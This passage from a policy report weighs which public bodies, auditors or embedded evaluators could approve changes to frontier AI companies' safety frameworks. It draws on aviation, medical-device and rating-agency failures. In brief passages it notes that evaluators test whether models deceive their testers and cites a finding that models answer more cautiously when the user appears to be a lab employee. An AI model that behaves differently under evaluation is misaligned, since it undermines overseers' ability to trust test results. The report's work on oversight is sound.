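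Neither government needed legislation to do this. If a company wanted to drop a commitment outside the institute's current remit, the institute might have no mandate to object. CAISI's remit also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it could oppose the AI Office over the same company's framework.

The White House's control over CAISI became much clearer in 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Senator Ted Budd wrote to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish where possible. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in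 *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and NIST's director took over temporarily. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as "tiny" and still without a permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same Associated Press story, CAISI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

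A rule against directors ruling on requests from a former employer would have addressed any concern about Burns's recent work at Anthropic without removing Burns, and it would have applied to everyone. A director who can lose the job in four days for political reasons has to consider which companies have allies in the White House before refusing one.

AI companies know people who can influence government decisions. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein recount how, in May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, had called that morning with concerns that some people in the industry shared. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June.

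A plan for a more independent public authority has stalled. In July, Claims Journal (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and be modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's interventions were excessive. Officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that work on it had stopped. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described the same delay in late August. In October, the president instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists its members as including the vice president,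 Bessent and the director of national intelligence, who leads it. These are senior political figures, and none of them is independent of the president.

British ministers have interfered less visibly, but they are also close to their institute. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister credits Leung with building the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. A person with both jobs would have to worry that refusing a company's request might lose the country an investment. Nothing suggests that Leung's dual role affected the institute's testing, and Leung has since left both full-time posts. If the institute is to have a veto, the same person should not hold both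 posts in future.

The AI Office is less dependent on any one politician, because it belongs to the Commission and gets its enforcement powers from legislation that the Commission can't repeal alone. It still faces political pressure. The Commission wants more AI investment in Europe, and the US government has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so a dispute over even a footnote in an American company's safety framework could become part of a trade negotiation.

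### What the institutes know

The British institute has the best public record of finding problems that companies missed. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found.

CAISI's staff are capable too. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them into an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI has also worked with outsiders on tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risk, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*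 (2026) described as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISI.

The publishing ban makes CAISI's more recent work hard to judge. NIST still lists methods documents, including a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Uplift is the central question in any change to a weapons threshold. NIST also lists assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The public can see CAISI's methods and its opinion of foreign models, but cannot tell whether it would have caught an error in an American company's risk assessment this summer.

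Capacity is a more immediate difficulty. The proposed order on voluntary reviews provided for up to 90 days of access before a release. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model, since companies had recently released six in three months. Reviewing framework changes would add to that workload, and each loosening would need people who understood the relevant danger.

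A frontier company can pay a senior researcher several times a government salary. CAISI was openly looking for specialists in March 2026 (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation on the centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is roughly the British institute's present funding. Governments can offer researchers other benefits, including classified information about threats and a chance to study models from every company, but CAISI will be less appealing if its staff can't publish.

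The AI Office has less of a public testing record than either institute. But the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel of up to 60 specialists can alert it to risks. The office could bring in a biologist and a security engineer for a single decision without employing either permanently.

### Immunity and what it does to incentives

Someone harmed by a bad consent decision probably could not collect damages from the US government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims against the government, but excludes those based on a "discretionary function", a judgement that the law leaves to officials. The exclusion applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

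The Supreme Court applied the exclusion to safety certification in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). After a lavatory fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people aboard, claimants argued that the government had negligently certified the design. The Court rejected the claims, ruling that the government had discretion over how closely to check a manufacturer's work. An institute's judgement that a weaker security standard was acceptable would very likely get the same protection.

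Officials lose this protection when they skip a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving the test data its rules required. The Court let that claim proceed. A law creating a consent role could use this distinction by requiring the institute to obtain the company's raw results and repeat at least one test before agreeing. Consent without those steps could then expose the government to a claim. A claimant would still have to prove causation, which would be difficult after a pandemic or a large cyberattack.

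British courts rarely hold regulators liable in negligence for harm caused by the firms they supervise. Under EU law, the Commission has to pay damages only if the breach is sufficiently serious.

Immunity removes most of the legal risk of consenting to a harmful change or refusing a change. The institute could refuse without fearing a ruinous claim for delay, which is an advantage over a small private body. But its officials would still face political risk, which can change in a few weeks. In May 2026 the president postponed the order on voluntary reviews because he thought it might weaken America's lead over China. In June his administration imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. An official trying to protect their career would have leaned towards consent in May and refusal in June, whatever the merits of the change.

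### Boeing and the delegation of safety checks

Aviation shows how a public regulator can keep its legal powers and still lose control of compliance checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new airliner design, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays its employees while they do this work for the government. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving a wrong reading from a single sensor.

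The US House transportation committee's final report on the design and certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated authority knew of this, but nobody told the FAA. The committee also criticized FAA managers for overruling their own specialists, who wanted better protection of the rudder cables from engine debris, after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with delegated authority, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

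The fact that specialists were overruled comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture. But concealment explains part of the failure. Even a regulator loyal to the public can be deceived when the company controls the test results, and prosecutors later charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA.

An AI institute would be under more pressure to delegate than the FAA was. It would have far fewer staff, and the company would hold the model, the computers and most of the data. The company's own employees would end up running the tests that supported its request to loosen the framework. That may be unavoidable for some tests, but the institute should choose those tests and repeat a sample itself. Congress took a similar view of aviation in 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf and created penalties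 for managers who interfere with them.

A public authority can also get too close to a company by stationing staff there. The November 2026 paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes resident examiners, like the supervisors who work inside large banks. They would have better access, since they could ask questions while a company was drafting a change. But resident examiners have a record of deferring to the companies they oversee. After the financial crisis, the finance scholar David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and described excessive deference to the banks. One employee told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks. If governments adopt the idea for AI, the examiner should gather evidence and someone who works elsewhere should decide whether to consent to the change.

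The field is small, and people often move between the companies and those who design their oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) advises on how to implement California's frontier AI law. By publication, one author had moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that handles AI incident reports, and one of the paper's advisers to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but many people qualified to sit on a public consent panel will have similar histories. That is a reason to publish members' conflicts of interest and require members to stand aside when they have one.

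### State attorneys general

State attorneys general are public authorities that don't answer to the White House. Voters in Delaware and California elect theirs, and both offices supervise charities. OpenAI began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed to satisfy both offices before completing its reorganisation in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a business that can make profits for investors.

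Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a conditional statement of no objection. The Foundation can still appoint and remove the business's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the company's mission, not investors' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a parallel agreement with commitments on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping OpenAI in the state.

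Under the terms Delaware announced, Jennings receives advance notice of significant changes to corporate governance. Abolishing the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a release should trigger that notice. Raising the Critical threshold for cybersecurity would be an amendment to the *Preparedness Framework*, and nothing in the announced terms of either agreement gives an attorney general a right to approve that.

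Being notified of a governance change does not give an attorney general a veto over it. An attorney general who objected could negotiate or go to court under charity law, where the dispute would be about OpenAI's charitable purpose. The prospect of a lawsuit is a serious threat when a company is trying to remove a safety body. But a lawsuit would be a clumsy way to contest a reworded threshold, because a judge would have to decide whether a technical judgement betrayed the charity's mission.

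California's attorney general can also enforce the state's frontier AI law, which penalizes developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks. But a company that loosens its framework and then follows the new version may not have broken the law. These offices also lack the staff to judge a model's capabilities, and charity law doesn't give them the power over Google or Anthropic that it gives them over OpenAI. They would be more useful for enforcing a consent arrangement. OpenAI could promise them that it won't loosen its framework unless a named technical body agrees, and an attorney general could sue if OpenAI ignored that body.

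### Bills that would strengthen CAISI

Congress has considered establishing CAISI in law. According to Transformer, the AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and raise the centre's budget to $20 million. Under a draft text from the House Science Committee (2026), the Commerce Secretary "may" study moving the centre or giving it more authority, which leaves the decision to the department that now controls it. According to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill would also create the centre by statute but keep most of its functions voluntary, and would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035.

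The draft Great American AI Act would go further, authorising $100 million and having CAISI license organisations that audit AI companies. The companies would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As described, none of these proposals would require CAISI's agreement before a company changes its framework. A statute would help by making the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop a president from replacing the director. A bill meant to create a consenting body would therefore also need fixed terms and limits on removal. The courts have recently been unsympathetic to such limits for officials who exercise executive power.

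### Would this be licensing without a statute?

If a government must agree before a company changes its voluntary rules, it starts to look like a licensing authority. Licensing normally rests on legislation that defines who needs permission, what standard applies and how to appeal. A clause naming CAISI in a company's framework would define none of these things. The current administration has also ruled out mandatory approval. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the June order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Policy Press reported that Sacks still worried that voluntary reviews might become compulsory, even after the drafters had added such language.

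Requiring consent to loosen a framework is narrower than requiring a licence, because a company that failed to get consent could still develop and release models under its existing rules. The difference is smaller in the cases that matter most. If a company has promised not to release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard, and cannot build the safeguard, it cannot release the model unless the outside party lets it drop the promise. The company's investors would see a refusal as much like the denial of a licence.

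Whether the arrangement is voluntary depends on how the company can leave it. If it can withdraw at a week's notice, the arrangement is clearly not a licence, but it wouldn't protect the public much. If a contract or charter holds the company to its promise, it has bound itself, as it would to a lender. The objection is strongest if the company stays only because it fears what the government might do. That fear would be reasonable, since the government used export controls against Anthropic in 2026, and Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes to a model at officials' request before releasing it.

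The same events also weaken the objection because the government became involved even without a formal role. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who described the informal alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless". Even the government's voluntary testing framework, finalised in August, was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A written consent rule with a deadline and published reasons would give a company more protection from arbitrary treatment than it has now.

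American law already has a similar arrangement. When the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, accuses a company of deceiving the public, the company often settles by accepting a 20-year order. The company can't relax the order's terms without the agency's agreement, and breaking them can be costly, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over breaches of an earlier privacy order. The agency must allege a violation to obtain such an order, so a cautious AI company couldn't just ask for one. A short statute could create an opt-in version, in which a company registers specified commitments, the public body must answer by a deadline, and either side can go to court.

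Without a statute of that kind, the objection largely succeeds against CAISI. The nuclear regulator's right to approve weaker safety programmes, by contrast, comes with a licence that Congress requires. The objection has little force against the AI Office because elected legislators gave the Commission its powers over models. They would still have to add a power to approve framework changes in advance.

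### How public bodies do on the four tests

Only the AI Office comes close to passing the independence test, because a company cannot cut off its funding or its access, though it is vulnerable to pressure from other commissioners and from Washington. The British institute's funding is securely independent of the companies, but it needs their permission to see the models. CAISI has the same access problem and fails more clearly, since the White House can remove its director and stop its publications. The two attorneys general are independent enough to refuse OpenAI, but they have no similar authority over its main rivals.

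The British institute has enough expertise today. CAISI probably would too if it had several times its budget. The AI Office could hire the expertise it lacks, but it hasn't yet shown that it can judge a difficult change. No attorney general should decide a technical request without a specialist body's advice.

All of these public bodies would face almost no legal liability for wrongly giving consent. This weakness is tolerable because the same immunity lets them refuse with little legal risk, and legislators could make them liable for skipping steps without exposing every judgement to a lawsuit.

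The risk of capture is high at CAISI, where a company can bypass the staff and appeal to the White House, and moderate at the other two. If any of the three relied on tests that the companies run themselves, that would be an early warning of capture. A public body with a veto should have to publish which results its own staff reproduced for each decision.

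## Accredited auditors and independent evaluators

Private organisations can repeat a company's tests without waiting for a legislature to act, and AI companies have begun to give some of them access. Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, study whether frontier models have dangerous abilities or deceive the people testing them. General assurance firms, such as accountancy networks, consultancies and cybersecurity assessors, check companies' controls in many industries. An accredited auditor could come from either group, but a separate authority has examined its competence and impartiality and can withdraw its accreditation.

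### Accreditation in late 2026

No authority appears to accredit auditors for frontier AI safety. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) called for an accreditation programme and for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's status. In September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that the field still had no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

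Accreditation exists for the related task of auditing how companies manage AI. Schellman, an American assessment firm, is accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management, and it certified Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate shows that a company has processes for identifying AI risks, assigning responsibility for them and reviewing the results. An assessor can award it without judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The EU AI Act also provides for designated assessors, but they examine certain high-risk products, not general-purpose models.

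Whoever appoints an auditor today also has to do the accreditor's work by checking the firm's staff, methods, finances and past mistakes. A certificate in AI management is weak evidence on all of these, though it may be better evidence of the firm's record-keeping.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

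1. internal controls on models during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

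In early December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

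Under these deadlines, a company will choose its auditor before finishing the standards that the auditor will apply. The auditor might improve the standards by commenting on drafts, but it would then be assessing its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about evaluators who helped design the controls they review, and complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who can be an auditor. The complaint still looks fair, since two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

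For a consent rule, the larger gap is that the accord does not address changes to safety frameworks. If an auditor assesses whether controls meet the company's own standards, the company could pass the audit because it had loosened its framework.

### Evaluators with desks at the companies

Anthropic went beyond the accord in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), although Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information.

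Within weeks, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much that exception can cover. The assessment examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

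This assessment is close to the work a consenting party would have to do. Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for automated AI research in July, and anyone judging that change would have wanted to know how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. METR's staff could see evidence of this, which no outsider could a year earlier, but they reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If METR had been deciding on the July change, readers would have learned its decision but not most of the evidence behind it, so a second panel with the same access would have to check the reasoning.

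OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Such a delay would matter more for consent than for ordinary research, because a warning published after a launch cannot affect the decision to launch.

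Neither company has given its evaluators any power over the text of its framework. The evaluators can find that a model is dangerous and publish the finding, and the company can then change the rule that the model broke.

Critics doubt that people who work inside a company can stay independent of it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks and end up criticising their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also said auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Both points seem right, so embedded evaluators, like resident government examiners, should gather evidence and leave the decision to someone who works elsewhere.

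Embedding may also skew test results. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The average effect was small, but models tended to give more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. An evaluator using a company laptop and internal tools might look like an employee to the model, and so see its most cautious behaviour. Embedded evaluators should repeat some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

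### Conflicts of interest

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on the company's permission. The essay relies partly on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. SE Gyges thinks accountants in the same position might have to withdraw.

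Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports would probably not require METR's staff to withdraw. The rules cover family, partners and housemates, but not close friends or people who share an office building. The omission may be deliberate, because disqualifying reviewers over friendships would exclude much of a small field. Requiring reviewers to declare friendships would be more practical.

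The October announcement says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. This seems stricter than those rules, which object only to reviewers who depend "entirely" on AI companies. But operational dependence is hard to avoid when the company supplies the desk, the laptop and the model.

Commercial ties are a more serious problem. Anthropic also named Accenture, a large consultancy, as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group, for which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 people to work with Anthropic's models. This gives Accenture an interest in those models' success even if it owns no shares in Anthropic. An accountancy firm with a comparable joint venture with an audit client would normally have to give up either the venture or the audit.

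A conflict of interest can also push an assessor towards refusing. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. A small investment by a rival probably has no effect on Goodfire's research. But if Goodfire held a veto, OpenAI could reasonably object that a competitor would profit from a refusal. Conflict rules for a consenting party should cover interests in every frontier developer.

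### Why relaxing a rule is different from checking compliance

An auditor checking compliance looks for evidence that the company followed a given rule. Suppose the framework requires a full set of tests every three months. The auditor reads the dates on the test records, checks that they are genuine, and reports whether the company was late. If the company asks to test every six months instead, the auditor cannot determine from the same records how much danger might develop unnoticed between tests.

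The assurance profession's rules reflect this difference. Before accepting an engagement, an auditor must establish that suitable criteria exist, meaning standards definite enough for competent people to reach similar conclusions. A request to loosen a framework puts the standard itself in question. A careful general auditor would decline the engagement or ask someone else to supply a test, such as "the new safeguards must stop every type of attacker that the old ones stopped".

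Auditors sometimes judge a change of rule as well as compliance with existing rules. When an American listed company voluntarily switches accounting methods, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally requires a "preferability letter" in which the company's auditor states whether the new method is preferable in the circumstances. But the auditor only compares methods that published accounting standards already accept, and AI safety frameworks have no comparable list of options approved by an outside body.

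Auditors could still do much of the factual work behind a consent decision. When Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025, it argued that few employees could steal a model. A security auditor could count the people with access, examine the logs and try to copy a file without setting off an alarm. But an auditor is no better placed than other informed people to decide whether the public should bear the remaining risk.

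Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an auditor has verified. The levels range from limited checks that rely on the company's information to audits that can rule out significant deception by the company.

| Level | What the auditor can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
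| AAL-2 | A broader view of risk across the company, with more private information and less trust in its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Wider coverage with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so organisations that might sell or perform audits helped define what a good audit is. Their candour about the limits of present methods counts in the scheme's favour. AAL-1 is too low for consent, because the company that wants the change would supply most of the evidence for it. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, at least for the questions it has studied. AAL-4 would be ideal, given what Boeing hid from its regulator, but requiring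 it now would mean that no one could give consent.

The same paper recommends that audit findings expire when their assumptions stop holding. A consenting party could put the same condition on its consent. If it let a company drop a safeguard because a model scored poorly on a biology test, that consent should lapse when the company trains a model that scores well.

### Evidence on who pays

Auditors usually work for the companies they audit, and many people suspect that this makes them lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and negotiated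 the fee.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 under the old system and randomly moved 233 to a new one with several changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could not shop for a friendly one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a negotiated fee from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of sites soon afterwards and repeated about a fifth of the readings.
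4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same audit firms under both systems, which suggests that the arrangement caused the false reports more than the auditors' character did. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

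This evidence is unusually strong because random assignment rules out most other explanations. It does not show which change mattered most, since the plants got all of them together. It also concerns readings that another engineer could repeat within weeks. A second team could repeat the tests behind a consent decision, but nobody could check in the same way whether the decision itself was right.

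*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, points to the same conclusion. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies issuing bonds, while its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. On average, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The companies weren't randomly assigned, but the timing is hard to explain by anything other than the change in who paid.

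The frontier AI industry could copy central payment fairly easily. Companies would pay into a fund that someone else controlled, and the fund would pay the auditor the same fee whether it consented or refused. Random assignment would be harder, because perhaps only five or six organisations could judge a difficult request, and some would have a conflict of interest involving the company concerned. But even choosing randomly between two qualified teams would stop the company from picking the more agreeable one.

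Specialist nonprofits already avoid part of the payment problem. METR has relied mainly on donations, and in 2025 it said it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it had used free model access and computing credits. It therefore depends less on the companies' money than an ordinary auditor does, but it still needs their permission to study unreleased models.

### How much income from one client is too much?

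The international ethics code for accountants sets a numerical threshold for an audit firm's financial dependence on a client. If a listed company or similar public-interest client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the client's board-level overseers and consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion. If the dependence lasts five years, the firm ordinarily has to resign.

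An AI auditor that earned $20 million a year, including $8 million from one laboratory, would get 40% of its income from that laboratory, far above the accountants' limit of 15%. If its other clients kept paying $12 million, the auditor could accept only about $2.1 million from the laboratory without exceeding the limit. To keep the full $8 million, it would need total fees of more than $53 million.

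Now suppose the auditor spends $18 million a year, mostly on salaries. If the laboratory leaves after a refusal, the auditor loses $8 million in fees, and a $2 million surplus becomes a $6 million loss. If its assets and insurance total $10 million, an auditor considering only money would compare the certain loss of $8 million from refusing with a possible loss of $10 million from a bad consent. It would consent unless it thought serious harm was more than 80% likely. Real auditors care about other things as well, but a safety check should not depend on their ignoring their own finances.

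A 15% limit on income from any one client would work imperfectly for frontier AI. An auditor that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get 16.7% from each, which is over the limit. It could comply by taking on banks or hospitals, which would make it more independent but draw its staff away from frontier AI. The limit also doesn't restrict dependence on the industry as a whole. If five AI companies each provided 14% of its income, the auditor would comply, but 70% of its income would come from companies with a shared interest in lenient decisions.

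A large firm can meet a limit on the share of its revenue that comes from one client even when the people doing the work depend heavily on that client. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000. That was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account had far more at stake than that share suggests. For a consent decision, the limit should therefore also apply to the office and the individuals doing the work.

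### Medical devices and the breast-implant cases

European medical-device law relies on private firms to consent to some product changes. Before selling a high-risk device such as a breast implant or a pacemaker, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a usually private organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. The manufacturer also needs the notified body's approval for later changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies.

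The notified body system resembles a consent rule for AI in almost every respect, including the weakness that companies pay the bodies that review them. But notified bodies judge changes against legal safety requirements, and authorities can restrict or withdraw their designation.

The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP never asked for approval of the change. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The German company TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP hid the evidence.

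PIP went bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in Germany. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they must take all necessary steps once they have evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation largely to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany's highest civil court a few months later.

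A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court disagreed in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found the company liable for part of the period.

This kind of liability came too late and too unpredictably to guide decisions at the time. An auditor reviewing PIP's records in 2005 could not have worked out what a mistake would cost, since judges were still disagreeing about it 16 years later. The cases also depended on process, especially which warning signs the auditor had seen and how it had responded. The threat of similar lawsuits might make an AI auditor keep excellent records and follow up obvious anomalies, but it would do less to improve difficult judgements made in good faith.

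Legislators responded to the scandal with rules that apply before harm occurs. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation requires surprise audits at least once every five years and makes notified bodies carry suitable liability insurance. Too few notified bodies qualified under the stricter regime in time to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, partly to avoid device shortages. Frontier AI starts with even fewer qualified firms, so a demanding accreditation scheme could leave nobody available to answer requests for a year or two.

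A consent rule for AI would also need a way to detect changes that the company never submitted. The company could leave its framework's text unchanged while testing less thoroughly or interpreting a threshold more leniently, much as PIP kept its approved design on paper. Surprise inspections and protected reports from employees would help detect such changes more than a longer application form would.

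### Rating agencies that declined to answer

Bond markets offer a less dramatic example that is more relevant to everyday consent decisions. In many deals that bundle mortgages into bonds, the contract forbids certain amendments unless the rating agencies confirm that the change will not by itself lead them to downgrade the bonds. This "rating agency confirmation" protects investors who are too scattered to examine every amendment themselves.

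The agencies had usually not signed the contract, so they had no obligation to reply. Reviewing an amendment took time, and a confirmation could embarrass them or lead to a dispute if the bonds later failed, so they often declined requests or didn't respond. Deals then got stuck over changes that nobody opposed, and lawyers began writing clauses that let an amendment go ahead if an agency declined or didn't respond to a second request. Under those clauses, investors could lose their protection because an agency hadn't replied.

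A change in the law in July 2010 showed more clearly how liability affects consent. For years, an SEC rule had protected the agencies from legal responsibility as experts when companies quoted their ratings in official offering documents. The Dodd-Frank Act removed this protection, so investors could sue an agency that consented to the use of its rating. The large agencies refused to consent. Because SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed bonds to disclose ratings in those documents, part of the market stopped almost immediately. Within days, the SEC told Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending business, that it would not act against deals that left the ratings out, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

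Congress had wanted more careful ratings, but the rating agencies refused to participate, and the rule that had made their participation necessary was then waived. An AI auditor would probably also refuse if a single consent exposed it to claims for a pandemic or a national blackout. The company would then complain, with some justification, that it could not get an answer, and regulators or investors would press for a rule that treated silence as agreement.

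A contract with an AI auditor should prevent this from the start by obliging the auditor to decide, paying it whichever way it decides, and keeping the old commitment in force until it does. The auditor's liability should be large enough to deter it from skipping required tests or concealing a conflict of interest, but it should not be liable for an honest judgement that turns out badly. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practices, without creating a gap in liability. Because such protection would leave the public uncompensated for an auditor's honest mistake, the AI company would have to remain liable for its own conduct.

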